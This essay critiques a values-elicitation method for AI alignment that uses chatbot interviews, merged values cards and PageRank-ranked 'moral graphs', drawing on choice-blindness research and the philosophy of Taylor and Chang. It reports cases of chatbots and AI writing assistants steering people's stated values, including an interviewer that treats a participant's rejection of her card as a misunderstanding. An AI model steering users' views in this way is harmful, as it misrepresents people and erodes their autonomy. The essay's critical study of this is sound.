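People readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same text, presented as their individual results. He had taken it mostly from an astrology book. Among other things, it described the reader as needing other people's admiration and tending to be self-critical. The students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

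Some values cards are so general that many people would accept them, like the personality description that Forer gave to all his students. Most religious people would accept a card about actions that align with their beliefs, and few people would refuse "Epistemic Humility". "Embodied Authenticity" is more specific. It includes sensations of openness or constriction in the body, and many honest people would reject it because they notice no such sensations, so we learn more about someone who accepts it.

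The value of an approval as evidence therefore depends on how often people would accept a card that wasn't theirs, which the institute did not measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 writes 200 cards, of which 100 fit their owners and 100 fit no better than a stranger's card would. Suppose also that people accept 89% of the cards that fit. The table shows what we could learn from a person's answer, depending on how many of the other 100 cards people accept.

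| Share of ill-fitting cards that people accept | Approved cards that really fit | Rejected cards that really don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 86% |
| 60% | 60% | 78% |
| 85% | 51% | 58% |

In the middle row, people approve 89 of the cards that fit and 60 of those that don't. Approval therefore raises the chance that a card fits only from 50% to 60%. A rejection is stronger evidence, because people reject 40 of the cards that don't fit and only 11 of those that do. If anything like this holds in practice, the most informative moment in the published transcript was when the participant said "No", which the chatbot treated as a misunderstanding to clear up.

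The institute wants cards that many people can endorse, and its report describes looking for a "relatable, more universal value". By that standard, it would be a success if strangers often accepted a card, and someone building a shared target might not care whose values it came from. But approval would then be evidence that the card is agreeable, and the institute couldn't also use it as evidence that the card captured one person's values. A developer who wants agreeable statements could have a model write them without interviewing anyone.

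### People who defend answers they never gave

Participants in the institute's study had just spent several minutes discussing their own lives, which should make an error in the card easier to spot. But research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they got something other than what they chose, suggests that people miss surprisingly large errors.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden how strongly they agreed with a series of moral statements, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing two with the opposite meaning beside the original ratings. The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers, including the two reversed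 ones. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one.

A reversed statement is easier to notice than a card that shifts someone's emphasis from an unborn child to religious consistency, so people could miss subtle errors on cards more often. But people may tick a box on a street survey without much conviction, whereas the institute's participants had told stories they would remember, which may have helped them spot errors. The Christian participant noticed what was wrong with her card straight away. Some of the Swedish participants may also have noticed the reversal and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, but someone could approve a wrong card for the same reason.

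A later experiment suggests that such errors can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of the political opinions that 140 participants had just given. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to give arguments for them. Explaining a view seems to help people adopt it, and the institute's chatbot asks participants to explain and elaborate throughout the interview. If it misreads somebody early on, the rest of the interview may lead them to adopt the misreading.

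Language models can have this effect without any trick. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other social issues with 2,582 participants. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence on them, and warning them about it, before or after, didn't prevent the shift. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text shifted attitudes less than receiving them while writing.

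Unlike those researchers' assistants, which were biased by design, the institute's chatbot interviewer wasn't built to promote a side on abortion. But its designers did want values that were personal, relatable and free of slogans, and steering everyone toward such values could change what people say they care about without favouring either party. That steering might also explain part of the agreement between Republicans and Democrats that the institute considers one of its main results.

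### The institute's reply

The Meaning Alignment Institute relies on its chatbot to double-check for planted values. In the published transcript, the participant could see only one check, the question about whether the card was accurate. Neither that question nor any check GPT-4 ran unseen caught the line about loyalty and blessing.

A stronger reply is that a good card should differ from what a person said. People who have never put a concern into words may recognise it when somebody else does, as when a friend's remark helps them make sense of a quarrel. If a card could contain only what the participant had already said, the interview would be no better than a survey with a comment box. On this view, the institute offers interpretation, and the woman's card failed because its interpretation was poor.

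*AI and My Values*, the study that gave people deliberately reversed charts of their values, offers some support for this. Its 20 participants, who came from varied cultural backgrounds, each texted a chatbot for a month, writing about 159 messages on average and covering about 110 topics. Besides charting their values, the software answered questions as if it were them and explained its reasoning. Participants praised it as a "third-person mirror" and liked that it connected parts of their lives they hadn't linked themselves. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

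Results from the same study are a reason not to assume that a description of someone's values is right because it convinces them. The AI system also predicted each participant's answers to a standard 57-question questionnaire about 19 values, and its predictions matched the actual answers moderately well. It tended to overrate self-direction (independent thought and choice) and underrate tradition. With 20 people and one set of models, this shows only that such a bias is possible. But a card writer with the same tendency would turn religious commands into personal beliefs, which is roughly what happened to the woman who began with Jesus.

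Participants in *AI and My Values* objected when the AI read too much into something they happened to mention, missed a cultural nuance or relied on a stereotype. They were most willing to accept answers in their name when the AI matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it. A values card has nowhere to record how strongly someone holds a value, so the woman who would never encourage another faith and someone who goes to church at Christmas could end up with the same four lines on their cards.

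### Checks that could fail

The easiest improvement is to require the card writer to quote the participant's sentence that supports each policy. Ordinary software could then confirm that the quotation appears in the participant's messages. This would be the only check in the procedure that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing" would have had no supporting quotation, so the chatbot could have asked the woman about it or dropped it. The card could still interpret what she said, but she and later readers could see how far each line went beyond her words.

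Someone who talks about a pregnancy scare may not want strangers to read about it, so only the participant and an auditor would be able to see the quotations. The chatbot's leading questions also produce quotations, such as her agreement that the Bible makes her more confident, so the software should ignore sentences that mostly repeat the previous question.

A decoy test would measure whether participants can pick out their own card, which the approval survey couldn't. A week after the interview, each participant would see their card and three decoys, all without titles, and pick the one that best expresses what they care about. The decoys should come from people who discussed the same message, so that participants can't find their card by its subject. Guessing would produce about 25 correct picks in 100. If 89 of 100 participants approved their card but only 30 picked it a week later, the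 approvals would show little more than that the cards were pleasant to read.

The choice of decoys determines what the test can show. One decoy should be a card that GPT-4 wrote from the participant's first message alone, and another should be a card written only from their age, sex, party and religion. If people preferred these as often as the real card, the interview added nothing that the model couldn't have guessed. A decoy that changes only one line of the real card would test whether participants read the details. The institute should give this test less weight, because few people remember wording and participants could well fail it even if their card describes them.

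A second writer can also check a card by working from the same transcript without seeing the first card. The two writers' attention policies should direct a reader to the same things. The second writer should be a person or a model from a different company, because two runs of GPT-4 would probably share the same habits and agree with each other. Disagreement would show which cards need another conversation with the participant, though not which writer was right. The proportion of such cards would be a fair measure of how much the writer contributes to the cards.

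The participant's later choices can test the card without relying on what anyone says about it. Researchers could show each participant pairs of possible answers to new messages and ask which they would rather ChatGPT gave. They could then compare how well a model predicts those choices from the participant's card, from a stranger's card and from the participant's opening message. In a similar study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked people for the values behind their preferences between answers to contested prompts, and turned those values into rubrics, which are explicit criteria for scoring an answer. The resulting scores predicted human rankings that the researchers hadn't used to build the rubrics. This shows that elicited values can help predict what a crowd will prefer, but the institute would need its cards to predict what each individual will prefer.

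In its 2023 report, the institute promised a related test, in which it would generate answers from the cards and ask participants whether those answers represented the values as they meant them. This would have quickly caught the problem with "Religious Adherence". The woman would only have had to read a reply that encouraged a Muslim user to follow the teaching of Islam. People who find it hard to judge a list of abstract phrases can often tell at once that an answer is wrong. It also helps if the test includes a user the participant would not have thought of.

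Interviewing people a second time would show whether their cards are stable, but the experiments on choice blindness suggest that a stable card may not be an accurate one. A person may give the same account a month later because it was accurate, or because they read it on the first card and came to believe it. To tell these apart, the institute could write a card for everyone after the first interview but show it to only half of them. If the people who saw their cards gave second accounts much closer to those cards than the other half did, then seeing the card had changed what they said about themselves. A further group could skip the first interview, to show whether the interview itself changes people's accounts.

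## Deciding when two people hold the same value

About 485 of the 500 participants in the case study reached a card, and software merged these cards into the 85 values in the finished graph. Merging was needed because a target drawn from a whole population has to show which values people have in common. Klingefjord and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check which group holds a value and where the group's boundaries lie, so a card must be specific enough that sharing it means something. Merging also prepares for the next step, in which participants judge which values are wiser. Those judgements can be combined only if several people judge the same pair of cards.

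### Three cards for one word

People often assume they share a value because they use the same word for it. The table paraphrases the attention policies on the 2024 paper's three "honesty" cards.

| Epistemic Humility | Honest Exchange | Embodied Authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about a claim, given the limits of one's methods | Precise phrasings, so that the listener responds to the intended meaning | Bodily sensations that show whether one endorses one's own words |
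| Humility at the boundaries of one's understanding | Details that do justice to the topic | Moments when words clash with an inner sense of truth |
| Clarity about which statements are facts and which are guesses | Opportunities to admit the limits of one's knowledge | Opportunities to speak from the heart, even at some risk |
| Purpose in changing one's beliefs after counter-evidence | Openings for the other person to share what they know | A settled feeling when words and actions match |

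Three friends who all say they value honesty might respond differently when a woman asks whether she should leave her job. The friend whose value is "Epistemic Humility" notices he has heard only her side of a quarrel with her manager, and tells her so. The friend whose value is "Honest Exchange" realises "you seem unhappy there" could sound like advice to resign, so she explains what she meant and asks what a good day is like. The friend whose value is "Embodied Authenticity" feels himself tense up as he begins to reassure her, and admits he thinks she should leave. A chatbot told only to be honest could do any of these things.

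Edelman made the same point in 2021, when he wrote that "honesty" is always short for a more specific policy. His examples include letting one's feelings about each topic show and heading off false impressions with a disclaimer. These are close to "Embodied Authenticity" and "Honest Exchange".

Cards for different values can overlap. "Honest Exchange" and "Epistemic Humility" both direct a person's attention to the limits of their own knowledge, so one shared line isn't enough reason to merge two cards.

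### How the software merges cards

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes the procedure:

1. The pool of shared cards starts empty.
2. After each interview, GPT-4 writes a new card, which the participant doesn't see yet.
3. The software turns the card's attention policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for nearby cards in the pool. It leaves out titles and summaries, so two cards don't count as neighbours just because both are called "Honesty".
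4. A prompt asks a language model whether any of these neighbours expresses the same value, using four criteria that must all hold.
5. If one does, the participant sees that card and the chatbot asks how well it represents what they care about. If none does, the new card joins the pool.

The three invented cards below, each with only two lines, show how the criteria work.

- Card A: **PRIDE** a child feels after finishing something hard; **MOMENTS** when a child wants to give up and needs encouragement to go on
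- Card B: **SATISFACTION** on a child's face when a difficult task is done; **POINTS** at which a kind word would keep a child from quitting
- Card C: **RELIEF** a child feels after dropping something hard; **MOMENTS** when a child wants to give up and needs permission to stop

| Criterion | Cards A and B | Cards A and C |
|---|---|---|
| People told to follow either card would pay attention to exactly the same things | Yes, to pride in finishing and to the moment before giving up | No, because A looks for chances to encourage and C for chances to let the child stop |
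| The author of either card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about | Yes | No, A's author would think that C lets children down |
| The cards have roughly the same level of detail | Yes | Yes |
| The authors would call any difference an oversight and agree to correct both cards | Yes, since only B mentions the child's face, and A's author would happily add it | No, each author would defend the difference |

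Cards A and B should merge, and A and C should not, although A and C have far more words in common.

The criteria can conflict. If B had a third line about noticing effort before the task is done, the word "exactly" in the first criterion would rule out a merger, but the fourth would allow it if A's author said he had simply forgotten effort. The procedure has no step for adding the missing line to A, so the participant with the fuller card would see A's version, and A would stay in the pool without the line.

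The number of values recorded can also depend on who arrives first. Suppose the model would match B with A and B with a fourth card, D, but would not match A with D. If B's author arrives first, A and D both merge into B, and all three people share one card. If A's author arrives first, B merges into A, and D becomes a second card because it doesn't match A.

In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute described a looser test, which counted two differently worded cards as the same value if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Two parents might both switch off the boy's computer at nine, one because he looks exhausted and the other because she wants him to learn to keep a promise. Based on that evening alone, the looser test would count these as the same value. The later criteria would count them as different values, which fits a definition of values based on attention.

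### Approving a card written for somebody else

If each participant produced one card and the pool held only the 85 values in the graph, about 400 people received a card that GPT-4 had written after someone else's interview. The "Religious Adherence" card may have come from an earlier participant in this way, which may explain its unsourced line about loyalty and blessing. The chatbot told the Christian woman that the card was an attempt to capture what she had shared, but the transcript doesn't show whether it was.

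The institute's documents also disagree about the order of events. In the main text of the 2024 paper, participants edit their card until they are satisfied, while in the appendix some of them see an existing card first. These accounts are compatible if people could edit a shared card, but then an edit would either change the card for everyone else who held it or create a new one. In the August 2023 post, participants first settle on a card they like, and the software then replaces it behind the scenes with an older match. The graph then contains someone else's wording, so participants' approval of their own card may not show that they endorse the one in the graph.

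Klingefjord and colleagues report that they showed participants the merged cards after the process, and that 95% felt their card represented them well. They don't say how many people they asked or how they worded the question. The result most naturally suggests that the matching worked, but the cards may instead have been loose enough to suit people who cared about different things, which the institute partly intended.

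The procedure tends to favour broad cards. Its second criterion applies in both directions, but the chatbot asks only the newcomer, not the person whose interview produced the existing card. Someone who looks for signs that a child is proud of finishing homework may accept an older card about "growth". The person with the "growth" card might find the homework card much too narrow, but is never asked, so the broad card can absorb the narrow one without anyone objecting.

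Klingefjord and colleagues hope to raise the figure to 99%, for instance by using the approval data to adjust the embeddings. This would help if the unhappy 5% had received the wrong card. But a system trained on approval may also learn to send everyone to the most agreeable card, which would raise the figure too.

A better check would show each participant both the merged card and the closest card that the model had rejected as a match. If 95% accepted the merged card and 40% accepted the rejected one, the model would be making a distinction that people recognise, but not if they accepted both equally often. It would also help to ask separately whether a card represents a person and whether they like it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used a similar separation. Its 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion on a public question, then rated how representative a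 summary was separately from whether they approved of the policy.

### How well models judge sameness

No published test appears to have measured how reliably language models match values cards. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text, and the embedding step looks less reliable than the final judgement.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, took statements from online deliberations and surveys and had a language model rewrite each in two ways. One version kept the wording but reversed the opinion, and the other kept the opinion but changed the wording. An embedding should place the version with the same opinion closer to the original. The best of four common embedding models did so in 48% of 875 cases, and the others in 27%, 8% and 6%. On ordinary statements, the same models picked the one a person would rate more highly 58% to 65%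 of the time, which is better than chance. Blair and colleagues conclude that the models mostly track wording, which usually correlates with opinion.

These models would probably place card C closer to A than card B. That does little harm if the next step rejects C, because the embedding only proposes candidates. It would be worse if the software never proposed B, because people who describe the same concern in different words would then get separate cards. Churchgoers and secular participants might appear to disagree more than they do. GPT-4 wrote all the cards in one style, which probably reduces the problem. Blair and colleagues got better results by training an embedding model on cases of this kind.

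The final judgement is easier to trust when the question is simple. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people checked 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and agreed with an automatic test of sameness 97% to 98% of the time. But those were factual and mathematical questions, for which a rewording either changes the answer or doesn't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had sorted texts into categories. In the studies where the human coders were more reliable, the models' labels matched a held-out person's about 89% of the time on texts that two other people had labelled alike, but 66% of the time on texts those two had labelled differently. The models' labels also differed from one another much more on the latter texts. Cards A and C are easy to compare, but most of the matches that affect the graph are likely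 to be close calls on which careful readers would also differ.

The wording of the prompt can matter too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, using four rewordings of the grading instructions. Human reviewers considered the versions equivalent, and an embedding model gave them an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, yet the graders' verdicts were often inconsistent across versions. A procedure that decides each merger with one prompt might therefore decide differently if that prompt were reworded. Mergers also assume that a language model would behave the same way with either text, but these results show that its behavior can differ even when an embedding model rates the texts as almost identical.

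When a language model and people disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing, the model can be right. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives an example in which a model lowered the similarity score of two sentences because one referred to an "Islamist" identity and the other to an "Islamic" one. The human benchmark treated them as equivalent. For values cards about religion, the model's stricter reading would be better.

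The institute could make its test more reliable by checking each direction separately. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two statements as equivalent only if each entails the other, and uses a model to check for entailment. For cards, the model would check whether a person following the old card would notice what each line of the new card describes, then repeat the check with the cards swapped. Merging a homework card into a "growth" card would fail this test. The institute could also use several models and several versions of the prompt, and show the participant both cards whenever the answers differ.

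### How fine the distinctions should be

Even a perfect judge would need to know how large a difference makes two values distinct. Klingefjord and colleagues think designers can adjust this threshold, since a language model writes the cards and can make them more or less specific.

Strict matching leaves more separate cards, which soon form more pairs than the participants can judge. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and the study collected at most 1,500 judgements, or fewer than one for every two pairs. Without any merging, 485 cards would form more than 117,000 pairs. Looser matching that left 20 cards would produce only 190 pairs, with about eight judgements each. The software helps by comparing only pairs that seem related, but the Meaning Alignment Institute still reported in October 2023 that only 71 possible arrows between cards had enough votes to consider. With more participants,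 strict matching would cause less of a shortage of judgements.

Loose matching makes comparisons easier by erasing the differences that the cards are meant to record. It also affects the institute's main finding that Republicans and Democrats agree. If a Republican who wants the girl to consult her pastor and a Democrat who wants her to talk to a counsellor both receive a card about "trusted guidance", part of their agreement comes from merging two different values into one card.

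Some of the study's figures fit the idea that its cards were rather general. When participants marked which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen message, they picked cards written for that message 38.2% of the time and cards written for other messages 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards contained little that was specific to any situation. The software had also selected cards close to the participant's own value, so even the cards from other messages were likely to appeal to them.

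Other researchers have grouped values very differently. *Values in the Wild* (2025) collected 3,307 values that an AI system expressed in conversations and grouped them into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reduced the values in people's and models' moral explanations to 60, and four of its five annotators proposed the same final list. People can evidently agree on how to group short labels. This is little evidence that they would agree on how to group whole cards, because a single label like "honesty" can cover several different cards.

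Another option is to group values by their effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorted the 266 clusters from *Values in the Wild* into four categories, according to how training a model on one value affected its behaviour on others. This would suit a developer, for whom two cards that produce the same chatbot are the same for practical purposes. But it has the same weakness as the institute's 2023 test, since people with different reasons would count as agreeing until a situation came up in which those reasons led them to different choices.

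The institute could record values at two levels, keeping each participant's own card under a merged one, much as *Values in the Wild* keeps its small clusters inside larger ones. Comparisons, where votes are scarce, could then use the merged cards, while an auditor could read the originals and undo a bad merger. The institute could also ask everyone who shares a card what the chatbot should look for in a new case, such as that of a pregnant girl whose pastor supports abortion. If they disagree as much as randomly chosen participants do, the card has joined people who don't hold the same value.

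## Asking which value is wiser, and whether that captures reflection

Reflection can clarify what a person cares about, confirm it or change it. Suppose a mother whose son won't do his homework thinks about it for a week. She may realise that she never cared about the homework itself and wants him to feel capable. She may listen to what other parents care about and decide that she was right to begin with. Or she may stop caring whether he obeys and start caring whether he enjoys learning.

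A values card can't show any of this happening, because it records what a person values on a single day. The interview may help the person clarify a value before the card exists. To represent change, the institute relies on the arrows of the moral graph, each of which runs from one card to another that participants judged wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to having people vote on the cards because people's values "change productively over time", as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed. A vote would favour the values most people have reached so far over those a few have gone on to learn. They describe the graph as a map of moral learning, so whether their format captures reflection depends largely on whether the arrows record learning or something else, such as a preference for a well-told story.

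### What counts as a gain

Part of the institute's idea of wisdom comes from Charles Taylor, whose *Explanation and Practical Reason* begins with the dispute over abortion. Each side starts from something it finds self-evident, so neither can persuade the other, and many onlookers conclude that reason can't settle moral questions. Taylor blames this conclusion on a mistaken picture of argument, in which one side has to prove its view from premises that everyone accepts. He thinks people can often show that going from one view to another is a gain, without showing that the new view is the final truth.

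In one of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and half assumes that nobody resents a person they love. Once he sees that people can do both, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, not because it scored higher on some test. Taylor would also count it as a gain to remove a contradiction or to notice something relevant that one had ignored.

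Taylor adds a condition from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A convincing story must lead from the old view to the new one, and no similarly plausible story may lead back. Joe could return to his old uncertainty only by becoming confused again. The condition also applies to science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball once it has left the cannon. In Galileo's physics, a moving body keeps moving without a mover, which answers the question and explains why the Aristotelians were stuck. Nobody could tell a convincing story in which physicists went back to Aristotle and understood more.

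A gain of this kind means only that people who hold the old view would do better to adopt the new one, which a still better view may later replace. Taylor stresses that it may imply nothing for people who hold some other view, and he accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes. A relativist could object that most people who change their minds think they have improved, whichever direction they went in. Taylor's main defense is the condition about the reverse story.

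### A value that includes others

The institute's other source is Ruth Chang, who asks how people can weigh very different considerations against each other. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) imagines evaluating two philosophers for a job. One is more original and insightful, the other is clearer and knows more history, and the evaluator concludes that the original one is better overall. Chang thinks this is possible because the evaluator has a more comprehensive value in mind, philosophical talent, which includes originality and clarity and determines how much each counts.

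Chang believes the same holds when the considerations have little in common, as when someone decides whether to do their taxes or walk in the park. The comprehensive value then usually has no name. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she argues that people easily overlook these nameless values, although they help to resolve conflicts between morality and a person's own interests. The girl considering an abortion may face that kind of conflict.

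Values cards suit this theory rather well. A card can describe a nameless value by listing what a person would look for. The institute also ties each comparison to a context, which fits Chang's view that the weight of a consideration depends on the circumstances. Not everyone accepts that people need nameless values, and Okapal criticises Chang's defence of them in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. The institute doesn't need the full theory, only the claim that people sometimes find a value that balances two others.

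### The definition of "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues combine Taylor's and Chang's ideas in Definition 2.3. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This may be because A clarified what was really important about B, as in Taylor's account, or because A balanced B with other important values, as in Chang's.

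Chang's account fits the definition less well than Taylor's does. In her account, a broader value keeps its parts, so an evaluator who judges philosophers by their talent still looks for originality. Under the definition, the person no longer needs the old value, which is safe only if the new card includes whatever was worth noticing on the old one. A reader can check this by going through the old card line by line and asking whether someone who followed the new card would still notice the same things.

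The definition also requires that the person has learned to choose by the new value, and so has tried both values. Joe meets this requirement, but someone who has only read about Joe doesn't.

Asking which value is wiser also leaves out what Klingefjord and colleagues call "shifts in focus", which they distinguish from gains in wisdom. In these shifts, a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. In their example, from the parenting message, participants agreed that "Igniting Curiosity" was wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when motivation was the problem, but found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since each is important in its own way.

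The distinction is reasonable, but people often change through shifts in focus. A man whose brother dies may start to care about his family more than his career. He hasn't found out what he really wanted from his career, so an arrow in the graph would misdescribe his change. The graph therefore records change only when someone can describe it as clarifying or balancing what the person already cared about. It handles clarification best of the mother's three possible outcomes.

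The method has no good way to record that a value has held up against a challenge. Suppose participants consider a move from "Inspiring Discipline" to a rival value, and most conclude that the person in the story has learned nothing. The software then draws no arrow, so a value that has survived several challenges looks just like one that nobody has challenged, although most people would trust the first far more.

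### How the software makes a comparison

Participants are given the pairs of cards to compare. A prompt first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards from a group, GPT-4 then works in steps to write a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. The table paraphrases GPT-4's output for the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", in the context "When motivation is an issue".

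| Step | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | Fostering a sense of achievement and personal growth |
| What became clear about the old value? | Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone |
| What happens to "EXAMPLES of discipline"? | Curious people can be inspiring examples too, and they often achieve great things |
| What happens to "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline"? | Guiding people towards their passions takes their place |
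| What happens to the "SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT"? | Following one's curiosity can give an even more fulfilling one |
| The finished story | The narrator is worn out by routines, talks to a friend about astronomy, reads about it for hours, and concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way |

The participant sees the story and both cards, and says whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or "not sure". The software picks stories close to the participant's own value, and draws an arrow if a majority say yes.

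The stories are meant to keep participants from picking whichever card they like more, as many would if they saw only two cards and the word "wiser". Klingefjord and colleagues write the stories to suggest the kind of gain described in the definition, but admit in a footnote that this doesn't guarantee participants judge wisdom in that sense.

The astronomy story still fits the definition badly. The narrator first looks for what both values are really about and finds achievement and growth. Discipline and curiosity then become two means to something else, and the narrator prefers curiosity because it works better. But by the institute's definition, a mere means isn't a value. A father who admires discipline for its own sake would not share the narrator's view of it.

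The new card also fails the line-by-line check. "Igniting Curiosity" includes moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. None of these would direct anyone to the strategies or role models on the old card. GPT-4 had written that curiosity can beat discipline "alone", which leaves room for both, but the narrator of the finished story needs no discipline at all.

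The story also has little to do with the boy. An adult's enjoyment of reading about the stars doesn't show how a ten-year-old will get through his homework. The boy already spends all his time at the computer, and his eyes may well light up there.

### The story in the other direction

Suppose a participant read this instead: "I used to believe curiosity was the key to success. I took up the guitar, Spanish and astronomy, and dropped each when it became difficult. Then a friend persuaded me to practise the guitar for half an hour every morning. After a few months I could play well enough to wonder how the songs worked, and I have been curious about music ever since. I realised that discipline keeps curiosity alive."

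Many people would say that this narrator became wiser too. If so, the move from discipline to curiosity fails Taylor's condition, because an equally plausible story leads from curiosity back to discipline. Perhaps neither value is wiser in general, and the two narrators needed different advice. Or perhaps a value that combines curiosity and practice would be wiser than both, as one would expect from Chang's theory.

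Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the arrows, but they describe no control in which participants read a story in the reverse direction. If participants saw a story in only one direction, their agreement doesn't show that they would have rejected the opposite one.

GPT-4's way of telling the story also makes it awkward to answer "no". The narrator looks back on a change, explains what was wrong with the old life and ends with a realisation. To answer "no", the participant has to decide that someone who sounds happier and more thoughtful has misunderstood their own experience. People in the earlier choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never held, so it would not be surprising if people also accepted a plausible story about someone else.

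Taylor extends his idea from people like Joe to conversations between people. A friend can suggest to Joe that he is confusing two feelings, and a social worker can suggest to Pete, an angry teenager, that he is wrong to expect special treatment as the eldest. But the suggestion succeeds only if Joe or Pete accepts it and the confusion clears. In the institute's study, strangers vote on a change in a person who doesn't exist, so that person can't confirm whether the interpretation was right.

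### Counting votes and following arrows

Once the arrows exist, the software finds the best card for each context using PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. In the moral graph, a card passes its score along its arrows to the cards that people judged wiser.

An invented example has four cards about the homework: B for obedience, C for discipline, A for curiosity and D for understanding this particular child. Arrows run from B to A, C to A, and A to D. If the software counted each arrow as one vote, curiosity would win two to one.

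PageRank scores each card by the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on it while moving from card to card. At each step she follows an arrow with a probability of 0.85 (the "damping" factor), and otherwise she jumps to one of the four cards at random. No arrow leaves D, so from there she always jumps at random.

- Every card receives the same amount from random jumps. Call it *b*.
- No arrows lead to B or C, so each of them scores *b*.
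- A receives *b* plus 0.85 of the scores of B and C, which makes *b* + 1.7*b* = 2.7*b*.
- D receives *b* plus 0.85 of A's score, which makes *b* + 2.295*b* = 3.295*b*.
- The four scores add up to 7.995*b* and must equal 1, so *b* is about 0.125.

| Card | Votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| D, understanding this child | 1 | 0.41 |
| A, curiosity | 2 | 0.34 |
| B, obedience | 0 | 0.125 |
| C, discipline | 0 | 0.125 |

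Card D wins because it beat the card that beat the others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruitment. An employer could let everyone in the world vote for a candidate, or ask each person for the best candidate they know and follow the referrals. The second method is more likely to find an unusual talent, as long as people know the candidates they recommend. In the study, however, people made their referrals after reading a paragraph about a fictional person.

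A single arrow can also change the scores a lot. If the arrow between A and D pointed the other way, A's score would rise from 0.34 to 0.54 and D's would fall from 0.41 to 0.15. The winner could therefore depend on the direction in which GPT-4 happened to write one story. A narrow majority would be enough to set the arrow, because eight votes to seven produce the same arrow as fifteen to none.

PageRank also ranks values against each other when no participant has compared them. In the example, understanding the child ranks far above discipline, though nobody compared the two. People who prefer curiosity to discipline and people who prefer understanding to curiosity may have different reasons, and a parent could agree with the first group but not the second. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume these judgements carry over from one arrow to the next. They say the assumption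 seems to hold for at least one step, citing a question about cards one arrow apart, but the assumption concerns cards two or more arrows apart.

Here the institute goes beyond Taylor. His gains are comparisons between two views and need not imply anything about a third, whereas the graph combines a set of comparisons to pick an overall winner. This may be necessary, because a developer needs some way to choose. But the developer can claim Taylor's support only for each arrow, not for the final ranking.

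### "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. To test this, they used experience of the subject as a stand-in for expertise. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations about the abortion message in which participants mentioned that they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the conversations, or about 13.

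The researchers then tracked the rank of "Informed Autonomy" as the software processed more arrows. It rose to the top when they ranked cards by PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked them by direct votes. One would expect this pattern if experienced people know something that others can recognise once they hear the reasons.

This is the most interesting result in the study, but it concerns only one value for one message. According to the paper's abstract, the process "often" brings such values to the top, which is more than this result can support. The other 19 values came from the remaining 78% of conversations, and some of them may have fallen in the ranking. The researchers also don't report how common "Informed Autonomy" was among participants without the experience. If it was just as popular with them, its rise has little to do with expertise.

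GPT-4 may have helped this value rank well. Respect for a person's informed choice is a standard principle in medicine, and a chatbot's developers are likely to approve of it. If the model tended to write stories that ended with values of this kind, more arrows would point to them, and PageRank would magnify the tendency. That would also explain why the value ranked well when arrows counted for more and less well when votes did.

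Experience doesn't guarantee wisdom either. John Stuart Mill defended "higher" pleasures by saying that people who know both kinds prefer them. Taylor thinks this defence is muddled, because experienced people's preference for something doesn't show that it is worthier. The women's experience is a good reason to listen to them, but the institute still needs the reasons behind their values. Their own interviews contain those reasons, but the generated stories replace them.

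### One cycle and the missing comparisons

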